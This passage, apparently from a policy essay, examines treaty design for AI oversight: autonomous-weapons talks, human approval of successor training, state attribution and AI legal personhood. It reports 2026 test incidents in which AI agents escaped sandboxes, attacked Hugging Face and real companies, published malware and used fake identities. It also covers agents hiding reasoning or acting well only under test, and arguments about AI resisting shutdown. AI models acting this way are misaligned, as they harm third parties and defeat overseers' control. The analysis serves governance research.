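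The experts' final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, defines an autonomous weapon by what it is "capable of" doing without an operator's intervention, and no longer requires the weapon's parts to be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that this could cover sensors and software that merely might contribute to an attack, and that it would not always be possible to tell in advance which combination of them counts as the weapon. An AI treaty would have the same trouble defining "AI system" if one model writes the code, another tests it and a third launches the run.

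The chair of the experts also distinguished between choosing targets and choosing a kind of target. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said that a "specific group of targets" means one the personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If people name only a class of targets and the system chooses within it, the system still counts as autonomous. In AI research, a manager who tells an agent to "improve the model" has named only a class of changes, and the agent chooses which one to make.

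At the same meeting, Turkey said that the references to human judgement and control in the agreed text set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the rule on mission parameters allows autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised. This is a fair reading of the December draft, and a state that held it could sign the text and change almost nothing.

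In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve the detailed measures on human control in the July draft of the report. But it objected that negotiators had removed the restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, and had included no ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. A tank remains a military target, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon strikes it. Limits set in advance work only if the facts still hold when the machine acts, so the permission has to be narrower when more time passes between the human's decision and the machine's act.

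### The Review Conference of November 2026

States had to decide in November whether to turn this material into a treaty. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted at the United Nations for a resolution that Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cites as evidence of broad support for controls on AI weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

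The CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a text. The conference ran past its Friday deadline and ended on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to hold two more years of talks. Jurist reports that the experts are to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Magnus Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were removed by half past three.

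The United States prefers voluntary norms and argues that humanitarian law already governs how armies fight, whatever weapons they use. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports a senior diplomat's comment that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. Diplomats also told Le Poidevin that Washington had formally approached at least six governments for support. Russia, too, considers existing law enough and wants humanitarian concerns balanced against states' defence interests. Israel also opposes binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

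The seven states and their supporters reply that lawmakers did not write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Those laws place duties on states and individuals, and ThePrint reports that some governments want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability when a machine selects the target. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Swiss officials, who presided, defended the outcome as a significant step forward. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could take a more pessimistic view.

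The American argument has some force, because most of the draft's measures are ways of obeying rules that already bind armies. But a general duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians doesn't specify how long a drone may search for targets without new orders. One army could set the limit at ten minutes and another at ten days, each believing it complied. The case for a new treaty is strongest for numerical limits like these, but the drafts don't contain any.

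### The nuclear statement and the Beijing statement

Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement covers only one decision, and everyone knows who makes it. Neither government is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles, so neither gave up much, and the promise resembles the coordination problems described earlier.

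The promise's narrow wording is also a weakness, because it leaves out the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. If an AI system gives a false warning and a president has only a few minutes to act on it, the promise is still kept, because the president makes the decision.

No treaty has followed. In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, although the United States and Russia opposed it. The agreement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit appears to extend the idea to other military uses, though in vaguer terms.

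The closest precedent for the approval duty is a statement of "red lines" for AI from a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who met in Beijing in March 2024. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

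"Approval and assistance" is stricter than approval alone, because a human has to do part of the work. "Able to" is stricter still, because read literally it rules out a system that could retrain itself even if it never does. A developer would have to prove that the system can't. The example treaty forbids only the act itself, which is easier for a lawyer to judge, but it still allows systems that could do it.

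Governments have not adopted the Beijing line, and AI systems have since come closer to crossing it. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models, given suitable tools and told to replicate themselves, had made working copies in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. Humans had set up those tests, so it is arguable whether the models had human "approval and assistance". The scientists who proposed the Beijing line met again in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025 and issued further appeals.

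| Wording | Decision covered | Which human | Human's act | Limit on workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 2025 | Limits of a weapon's mission | Someone in a responsible chain of command | Sets limits beforehand | None per person |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Use of nuclear weapons | Not stated | "Control" | None |
| Beijing statement, 2024 | An AI system copying or improving itself | Not stated | Approves and assists | None |
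| EU AI Act, on identifying people at a distance | Acting on a match | Two competent, trained people with authority | Each confirms separately | None |
| Example treaty, duty 3 | Starting or redesigning a successor's training | One named person | Approves | None |

The last column is the one that 5,000 approvals a day would exploit.

### Whether human overseers catch errors

In 2022 Ben Green published a study of 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments, such as scores predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Green found little evidence that people could provide the oversight these policies required. They often deferred to bad advice, and when they overruled the algorithm they were often wrong. The policies could even do harm, because the promise of oversight made flawed software seem acceptable and shifted the blame to the clerk or judge overseeing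 it. Green proposed requiring agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to show evidence that their planned oversight works.

Green's study predates today's AI systems, which can explain and defend their suggestions. Their explanations could help an overseer notice a mistake, or make the mistake more persuasive. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who were trained in the use of AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73. The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients, but the errors lowered the scores even of doctors who had learned to be critical of AI.

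A larger experiment for the European Commission's research centre, also published in 2025, asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one, even though they had relevant jobs and the power to reject the AI's recommendations, which is roughly what many laws require of human overseers.

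Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that people using its coding agent granted 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a high rate alone does not prove carelessness. Another Anthropic analysis found that experienced users had moved from approving actions to supervising the agent. They let it work without asking in over 40 per cent of sessions, about twice the rate of newcomers, but also interrupted it more often. This may be sensible when a programmer can undo a mistake, but a trained model is much harder to undo once somebody has copied it.

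Nobody has run comparable experiments on people approving the training of a frontier model, but the existing results are still relevant to the two-person rule. If each reviewer misses 40 per cent of flawed requests and their mistakes are independent, only 16 per cent of flawed requests will get past both. If both rely on the same misleading summary, they may miss the same requests, and the share that gets past both will stay near 40 per cent. The two reviewers should therefore work separately and from the original material.

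A treaty could also require reviewers to catch a minimum share of flawed requests. The developer, or preferably an outsider, would slip flawed requests into the queue and count how many the reviewers caught. Fifty planted requests would give a rough estimate of the catch rate. If a team caught 45, its true rate would probably lie between 78 and 97 per cent. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, which becomes difficult once AI systems make mistakes that people don't recognise.

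### Measuring human participation in AI research

Some developers already publish figures that look like measures of human involvement. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A treaty drafter might be tempted to require human involvement in at least, say, 80 per cent of code changes.

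This would be a mistake, because developers can move the percentage without changing who is in charge. If humans touched 8,800 of 10,000 changes in a month, the human share is 88 per cent. The developer could raise it to 99.9 per cent by merging the other 1,200 changes into 12 large ones. If AI output instead grew until there were 100,000 changes and people still worked on 8,800, the share would fall to 8.8 per cent, though nobody had done less. "Steer or contribute" may also cover both writing a program and typing one line of instructions. The percentage also counts all changes equally, so the 12 per cent that humans did not touch could consist of spelling corrections or include the code that determines how the next model learns.

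Hours of human work would be harder to manipulate by merging changes, but a company could employ hundreds of people to do unimportant work. The share of AI proposals that humans reject or alter partly reflects how carefully they review them, but it should also fall as the proposals improve. The most informative measure might be how much the research would slow down if the staff went home for a week. A company could run that test for its own purposes, but few would run it for an inspector.

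For a treaty it is more practical to count how much computation AI systems can spend between one human decision and the next. The threshold then determines the workload. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H100 chips could complete these numbers of runs in a day:

| Size of run that needs approval | Most runs per day | Reviewers needed at one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 34,560 | 4,320 |
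| 10^22 FLOP | 346 | 44 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 35 | 5 |

These are upper limits, since chips also do other work. A threshold of 10^20 FLOP would either stop most research or again leave an employee pressing a button without careful review. At 10^22, one per cent of the training cap, careful review looks possible. As with the training cap, the rule has to count related runs together, or AI agents could learn a great deal from thousands of runs just below the threshold. Following the rolling text's approach to weapons, a human could approve a budget of computation for a stated purpose, and the agents could work within it but not enlarge it.

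With those choices made, duty 3 might read:

1. No AI system may begin work on training a successor without an approved budget of computation, which covers all related runs and may not exceed 10^22 FLOP. More work requires a new approval.
2. No AI system may change the successor's training objective, or the limits on its own work, without a separate approval.
3. Two named people must approve each request separately. They must be competent to judge it, have access to the code and test results, and not report to the head of the project.
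4. Nobody may decide more than eight requests a day. An unanswered request counts as refused.
5. The developer must keep a record of every request, the material each reviewer saw, the decision and the reasons.

With two reviewers for each request, the busiest case in the table at 10^22 FLOP would require 87 people. A company with 100,000 chips could afford this, but it could be hard to find 87 people who understand the work and don't depend on its success. Lawyers would still argue about the meaning of "successor" and "related runs", and the rule might not cover an engineer who starts a run on an AI system's advice. A stricter version would apply to every run above the threshold, whoever started it, so that a developer couldn't avoid the rule by having a person start the run.

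### The cost in speed

One objection is that human review takes time, so states that obey the rule will fall behind those that don't. How far behind they fall depends on how long the review takes compared with the work. A one-day review before a 30-day training run adds about 3 per cent to the time needed. If AI systems could redesign and test a model every hour, a one-day review before each round would make the work take 25 times as long.

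States could therefore have to give up a lot to follow the rule just when people most want it. In the repeated game, with the other values unchanged, the promise can survive a delay of 22 periods before others notice a breach if skipping review is worth 3.2 to a state today, but a delay of only one period if skipping it is worth 20.

In war, this objection partly holds. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a defence that waits for approval may be useless. US military policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", allows supervised weapons to defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for people to respond to. AI training rarely has such a deadline. If the American lead over China is about seven months, as Finke estimates, a one-day review before each of seven monthly runs would use up one week of that lead.

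Budgets reduce delays further, because agents can continue approved work while reviewers consider the next request. The rule is also meant to cause some delay, since a review that never held anything up would be hard to distinguish from just pressing a button. But a government whose rival requires no review will still come under pressure to drop the rule as delays grow.

That pressure will probably first lead to requests for an emergency exception, for example to retrain a model that defends hospitals against a cyberattack. A drafter could allow up to 10^21 FLOP without prior approval in such cases, but require a full review within 24 hours and forbid a second use until the review is over. Without a fixed limit, a developer in a race could describe nearly any training run as urgent.

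## Deciding the legal position of AI systems

Suppose an AI agent starts training a successor without the approval that duty 3 requires, and no official or manager told it to. Whether a state has broken the treaty depends partly on the legal position the treaty gives to AI systems. There are five main options, from the least independent to the most:

- a regulated object, like a missile or a chemical
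- an instrument whose acts count as the acts of the state that uses it
- an agent built to obey the treaty
- an official helper that inspects, interprets or negotiates
- a party with rights and duties of its own

A treaty can use several of these legal positions at once. The draft text on autonomous weapons treats the machines as objects and places the duties on states and people. The example treaty does the same, since states make all three promises. This is the simplest position, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when a machine does something nobody ordered.

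### When an agent's act counts as the state's

A state is responsible for an act if the act breaches one of the state's international duties and the law treats the act as the state's own. Lawyers call the second condition attribution. The main rules are in articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts widely accept them as a statement of customary law, according to *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI.

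| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as ministries and armies | A defence ministry runs its own agent |
| 5 | Outside bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A contractor's agent decides visa applications |
| 7 | Any of the above, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity | The ministry's agent goes beyond its orders |
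| 8 | Anyone who acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A spy agency directs a company's agent |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later adopts as its own | A government endorses a hack by a company's agent and keeps the stolen files |

These rules ignore what the state or the person acting for it intended, which makes them easier to apply to machines. But the Commission wrote in its commentary that a state acts only where there is "some action or omission" by people. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that "some" requires little, and that a human who configures and starts an agent does enough. Other scholars think that current law does not support treating AI agents as agents of the state.

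### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and cut them off from the internet, except for a service that installed software. OpenAI (2026) first reported that the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that service and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the test answers. Its fuller report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes how agents with separate tasks set up a message board, shared discoveries and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI called these "dangerous actions that no human directed".

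Some of the agents considered in their written reasoning whether they were allowed to do this. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but noted that it might produce the solution. Another paused because its instructions did not cover real infrastructure, and a fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations after being wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet access. In four runs the oldest model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and kept going. Mythos 5 published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet,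 but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had the same trouble. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 test attempts between 25 and 28 July, according to a technical paper quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). In the worst case, described in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026), an agent running Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts based on real people to lobby one of its maintainers. The attempts failed. The institute notified GitHub, which hosts the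 project, and the users the agent had contacted. According to Out-Law, a law firm's news service, the institute knew of no real-world harm but called the episode "a serious security incident".

### Where attribution strains

If a treaty had already forbidden AI agents to attack other people's computers, the British case would be the easiest to attribute to a state. The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*), so its staff belong to a state organ, and Article 7 makes the state responsible for organs that exceed their instructions.

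But it was the agent that exceeded its instructions, and lawyers could disagree about whether the agent is part of the organ or a piece of its equipment. If it is equipment, the relevant conduct is that the staff started a test from which agents could reach the internet, which is different from attacking a software developer. If the agent is part of the organ, somebody still has to decide whether it was acting in an official capacity when it invented false identities. The line is fairly clear for humans, since a soldier who loots on patrol is acting in an official capacity and one who robs a bank on leave is not. An agent is never off duty, so perhaps everything it does on a government computer is official.

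Attribution probably fails altogether in the American cases, because OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies and there is no sign that the US government directed their tests. The United States would have only a duty of due diligence, meaning reasonable care to stop people on its territory from seriously harming other states. A government can meet that duty even if serious harm occurs.

Article 8 is the most disputed article for companies that work for a government. Under the Commission's commentary, a state that gives outsiders lawful instructions is not usually responsible if they carry them out unlawfully. It is responsible for acts under its "effective control", even if the outsiders ignored a particular instruction. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for such control in 1986, when it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels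 in Nicaragua but had not controlled the operations in which they committed abuses.

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that AI agents meet this standard more easily than rebels do, because they constantly depend on computing power that the state supplies and can cut off. The Hugging Face case shows a weakness in this argument, which is that the ability to shut agents down gives little control to someone who doesn't know it's needed. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and weren't exposed until an alert on 19 July. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using an improvised message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about it.

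The gap also gives states an excuse, because when an agent breaks a treaty to its government's advantage without orders, other governments cannot easily tell whether it was secretly ordered to. *Treaty-Following AI* calls such agents "henchmen" and cites experiments in which people who delegated a task to a machine found ways to make it cheat without explicitly asking. Machines also complied with dishonest requests much more often than human agents did.

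A drafter can avoid most of these arguments by making states answer for events, whoever caused them. Space law already does this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and a later convention makes a launching state liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor fell on northern Canada in 1978, nobody had to show that an official had intended the crash. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million.

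For duty 3, this would mean changing "let no AI system start" to "ensure that no AI system starts". The state would then be in breach whenever an AI system did so on its territory, even if a company's agent acted in secret. But honest states would often be in breach. Under a strict ban on intrusions by AI agents, the United States would have broken the treaty at least six times in 2026, counting the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI model's break-in to a website, and Anthropic's four cases. A treaty could survive this if the consequences depended on how quickly the state reported and stopped each breach.

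### How a treaty-following agent would work

Attribution determines who is responsible for an act after it happens, while treaty-following AI is meant to prevent the act. It adapts an earlier proposal for law-following AI, meaning agents that carry out their principal's orders but refuse to break the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, explain that such agents may matter most inside governments, because immunity, pardons and the difficulty of suing a state already make lawsuits and prosecutions a weak check on officials. AI agents, unlike officials, also have no fear of prison or disgrace.

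*Treaty-Following AI* applies this to states and to a single designated text. It focuses on agents that governments deploy, which would refuse any instruction that breached the treaty. Before it accepted a goal or took a step, an agent would:

1. look for conflicts between its instructions or plan and the treaty
2. find the provision at stake and work through its plausible readings
3. if the text is unclear, consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty, and rank the readings
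4. estimate the chance that the step would be a breach, and compare it with a level of legal risk that the treaty or tribunal has set
5. go ahead if the chance is low enough, or refuse and look for another way

The redrafted duty 3 allows a budget of 10^22 FLOP for all "related runs". Suppose an agent has used 9 × 10^21 FLOP and wants to run another experiment of 2 × 10^21 FLOP on different data. If the experiment is related to the earlier runs, the total is 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP and the agent needs a new approval. The agent estimates a 30 per cent chance that a tribunal would call the experiment related. The treaty tolerates only a 5 per cent chance, so the agent stops and asks.

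The tolerated risk of breach has to be very small because agents act so often. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that each agent will make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. If 1,000 of those decisions are borderline and carry an average 2 per cent chance of breach, one agent will commit about 20 breaches a year and 500 agents about 10,000. The treaty should also set the tolerated level. If one party chose 1 per cent and its rival 10 per cent, both could report that all their agents follow the treaty, even though the rival's agents would do things that the first party's agents refuse to do.

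A full legal analysis of every step an AI agent takes would be slow and expensive. Agents could do one only in doubtful cases, much as people consult lawyers, or reuse the reasoning of other agents that have faced the same question.

### Who certifies the text and settles its meaning

The agents on both sides have to read the same text. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests keeping a certified text in an authenticated database that agents can query, but leaves open who would certify it. The obvious candidate is the depositary, the government or organisation that a treaty names to keep the original. If the treaty were between the United States and China, both would probably want to approve every version, including translations. Otherwise a mismatch like the one between "Super Intelligence" and "AI" in their September statements could leave the two sides' agents following different rules.

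When the treaty's wording is unclear, an agent could apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation. It would start from the ordinary meaning of the terms, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It would also consider later agreements between the parties, their practice in applying the treaty, and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still obscure, it could consult records of the negotiations. An agent could search most of these sources faster than a human lawyer, though governments don't publish all of their negotiating records.

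An agent that relies on outside material can be manipulated. A government could flood the internet with false accounts of how states apply the treaty. Something similar has happened in politics. Researchers reported in 2025 that the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites, was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. A treaty could limit its agents to authenticated records, define its most important terms itself, and set up a tribunal to rule on disputes. The tribunal could also decide hypothetical cases, such as whether two runs on different data are related.

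A harder problem is that a text can have several defensible readings. A government's lawyers normally choose one that suits the government, and the government may want its AI agents to do the same. *Treaty-Following AI* doesn't settle whether agents should adopt the fairest reading or a favourable one, and suggests that parties might tolerate small differences. That could work for the format of an incident report, but it would work badly for the training cap, because a favourable reading of "one run" could let a party use several times the permitted computation.

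The paper argues that AI agents need not be legal persons. An agent would follow the treaty because its makers designed it to, much as companies already train models on written principles, and the state would still bear the duties. Legal personality could even do harm by putting a new legal entity between an act and the government that ordered it. But an agent with no legal status might reason that a treaty between states does not bind it. The paper therefore proposes a clause that expressly covers the parties' AI agents and makes their acts attributable to the state.

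### Whether models apply legal texts reliably

Models have become much better at law. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a standard set of legal tasks. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, whereas OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. That year, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, an international law contest for students. The judges gave the arguments average to superior marks, some nearly perfect, but found the legal analysis weaker than the writing.

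Other results bear more directly on whether agents could police themselves. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models to identify rules of customary international law. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but further questions showed that they had instead searched the general literature and relied on sources such as reports by non-profit groups. In a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathetic portrayals of the defendant. Law students did the same, but professional judges did not.

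All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Today's models are more capable, so legal skill may not remain the weak point. The incidents of 2026 suggest a different one. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, while Mythos 5 had the right rule but got the facts wrong. An agent trained to follow a treaty perfectly could still break it if it believed it was in a simulation, where the treaty would not apply.

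*Treaty-Following AI* concedes that today's agents are too brittle for the scheme, and lists a number of unsolved problems:

- An agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision, and training that punishes bad reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning.
- Agents may behave well only when they detect a test.
- Agents may prefer the readings their principals want to hear.
- When several agents share a task, each may judge its own part lawful although the whole is a breach.
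- Each new version of a model needs checking again.
- A state could run ordinary agents in a hidden data centre or through a private company.

Some of these are technical, and research may resolve them. The last is a problem of verification, and it remains even with treaty-following agents, because someone must still verify which agents a government is running, rather than what it has ordered them to do. That may still be an improvement, since inspecting a model could reveal less about a government's plans than reading its orders would.

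The parties would also need to decide how strictly agents should obey the rules. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. States also rely on some leniency. A government that missed the 72-hour deadline by twenty minutes would expect its partners to overlook it. If an agent refused all further work because of the delay, the treaty would be hard to live with.

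At first, AI agents are probably best used for narrow checks. An agent can check whether it has a valid approval and whether its runs total less than 10^22 FLOP without interpreting anything difficult. A treaty could require every agent that a government runs in an AI laboratory to make these checks, and leave people to interpret terms such as "successor" and "related runs".

### AI systems as officials and negotiators

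An AI system could also help carry out the treaty. It might compare company records with electricity use, answer a party's questions about the text, or propose compromises in negotiations. These jobs raise different legal problems.

The UN Charter forbids the organisation's staff to take instructions from any government, and parties to the treaty would want the same independence from an AI inspector. But an American or Chinese company would probably have trained the inspector, and neither government could easily rule out hidden loyalties in a model from the other country. Two models from rival countries could examine the same data separately, and human inspectors could review any disagreements.

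The Vienna Convention sets out how to interpret a treaty but not who may do it. An AI system is therefore free to interpret a treaty and act on its interpretation, but that interpretation would not bind anyone else. For an AI system to settle disputes between parties, the treaty would have to give it that power, and the parties would have to accept its rulings even when they lose.

Negotiators are subject to the rules on "full powers". The Convention defines full powers as a document in which a state's competent authority designates "a person or persons" to represent it, for example to adopt a text or to express consent to be bound. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need the document. If somebody without authority concludes a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

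One could argue that "person" might some day include a machine, but the surrounding rules are clearly written for human beings. A state can escape a treaty if another negotiating state bribed its representative, and its consent has no effect if it was obtained by threatening the representative. An AI negotiator takes no bribes, but a rival could change its behavior by hiding text in a document. The Convention's rule on fraud might cover this if the victim could prove it.

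A rule on exceeding instructions is more dangerous. If a government secretly tells its representative not to accept a cap below 10^24 FLOP, and the representative accepts 10^23, the government cannot use the secret limit to escape the treaty unless it told the other negotiators about the limit beforehand. The rule protects the other side, which can see only the representative's authority. After the incidents of 2026, few governments would want to take that risk with an AI agent. They can get most of the benefit by having AI systems draft and advise while a human signs.

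### What it would take for an AI system to be a party

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN itself could claim compensation from the state responsible. Reparation for Injuries, the Court's 1949 opinion, still provides the standard test of who can be a person in international law.

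The International Court of Justice described an international person as an entity that can hold international rights and duties and can bring claims to protect its rights. To decide whether the United Nations was one, the Court looked at what states had created the organisation to do. The Charter had given it its own organs and tasks, required members to assist it, and granted it legal capacity and immunities in their territory. The Court concluded that the organisation could not do this work without international personality. It added that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike, because their nature "depends upon the needs of the community".

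This test does not require a body or a mind, so it does not permanently exclude AI systems. But it starts from functions that states have conferred, and no state has yet given an AI system a public task that it could perform only as a legal person. Who must recognise a legal person also depends on how many states create it. The Court held that the fifty founding members, as the vast majority of the international community at the time, could create one that even non-members had to recognise. Two states could probably create one that only they had to recognise.

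An AI system could hold enforceable claims without becoming a party to the treaty. Foreign companies, for example, can bring claims against states under investment treaties, although *Treaty-Following AI* notes that companies have no general personality in international law.

In 2024, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein made the best-known case for giving AI systems such claims. They imagine AI systems that have different goals from humans and are capable enough to resist them. If the law treats these systems as property, people may switch them off or retrain them at will, so the systems have reason to strike first. People who foresee this have reason to strike first as well. Salib and Goldstein propose letting the systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that both sides would gain from trade as long as they kept the peace. They think a right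 to decent treatment alone would do much less for human safety.

The repeated game from the section on checking promises shows how this could work. Suppose that striking first is worth 5 in the first period, open conflict 1 in each later period, and an uneasy peace 2 in every period. Peace then holds only if each side gives the next period at least 0.75 of the weight it gives the current one. If trade raises the value of peace to 4, the weight needs to be only 0.25.

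The result fails if one side can win permanently. An AI system that could run power stations and chip factories without people would lose little by ending trade with them, so the case for rights is weakest for the systems people fear most. Another objection is that a company that controls an AI system's goals would in effect control its property and lawsuits. A government could also blame a breach on an AI system that owns almost nothing, leaving the injured state with nobody worth suing. Finally, rights are hard to withdraw once their holders can defend them in court.

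Some of what Salib and Goldstein want is possible without giving AI systems legal personality. For example, a developer could promise not to delete a model that reports a breach of the treaty, and owe that duty to a human trustee who could sue if the developer broke the promise. It is uncertain whether the model would believe the promise or care about it, but such an arrangement is easier to reverse than a general grant of rights.

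### Counting systems that can be copied

Any plan to give AI systems votes or seats needs a way to count them. In 1945 the Soviet Union had to bargain hard at the highest level to obtain UN seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia as well as its own, which gave it three votes. Copying an AI model to gain extra votes would take far less effort.

Suppose each running copy of a model has one vote and needs eight chips. The owner of 100,000 chips could cast 12,500 votes, and could double that by renting another 100,000 chips for the day of the ballot. Counting models instead of copies would not help, because a developer can change a few parameters and call the result a new model. Allocating votes by computing power would be more stable, but would give them to whoever owns the chips. Registration would limit the numbers if a government had to approve each entry, but would also let the government choose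 the voters.

It is also unclear whether copies of one model amount to one voter or many. In the Hugging Face incident, agents running the same internal model pursued different tasks, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". They also got in each other's way, and one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. Four copies of Opus 4.7 all kept attacking the same real company in separate runs, which looks more like the behaviour of a single voter. A thousand copies could hold anywhere from one to a thousand independent views, and the number may change with the instructions each receives.

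Limits on AI systems have the same problem. Capping each laboratory at 10,000 research agents would encourage laboratories to combine ten agents into one that does ten times the work. A limit on the computation the agents use is harder to evade, which is one reason to write duty 3 in FLOP.

### Clauses for the example treaty

For now a drafter has good reason to keep AI systems out of the two most independent positions and to be strict about who answers for them. The example treaty could add an article like this:

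1. Only states may be parties. No AI system holds rights or duties under this treaty.
2. Whatever an AI system does while a party's government uses it counts as that party's act, even if the system departs from its instructions.
3. Each party must ensure that no other AI system on its territory does what this treaty forbids. The response to a breach must take into account how quickly the party reported and stopped it.
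4. A party that grants AI systems legal personality in its own law remains fully responsible under this treaty.
5. AI systems may draft, translate and advise. Only a human with the necessary authority may sign, ratify, vote or withdraw on a party's behalf. If an AI system purports to do any of these things, the act has no effect and the party may not confirm it later.

Governments would resist paragraph 3 most. More states might accept a softer version that required only reasonable care, but a state whose companies' agents broke the rules could then argue for years about what was reasonable. A compromise would apply the strict version to the training cap and the approval duty, and the softer one to anything the parties add later.

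Paragraph 5 departs from the Vienna Convention, which lets a state confirm an unauthorised act afterwards. Under the Convention's rule, an AI system could announce a withdrawal, and a minister would then have to either confirm it or admit publicly that the government had lost control of its software. Under paragraph 5 the announcement is void, and a government that wants to leave must start again with a human decision.

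The treaty paragraph does not guarantee that the human who signs a notice of withdrawal has thought about the decision. A president could sign a notice that an AI system had written and recommended an hour earlier, with as little thought as an employee who approves 5,000 requests a day. Parties could require a cabinet decision or a vote in parliament before a notice takes effect, but many governments would object to treaty rules on how they make decisions. They might more readily accept a duty to name the officials who made the decision and give their reasons in writing.

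## Checking that the limits and the human decisions are real

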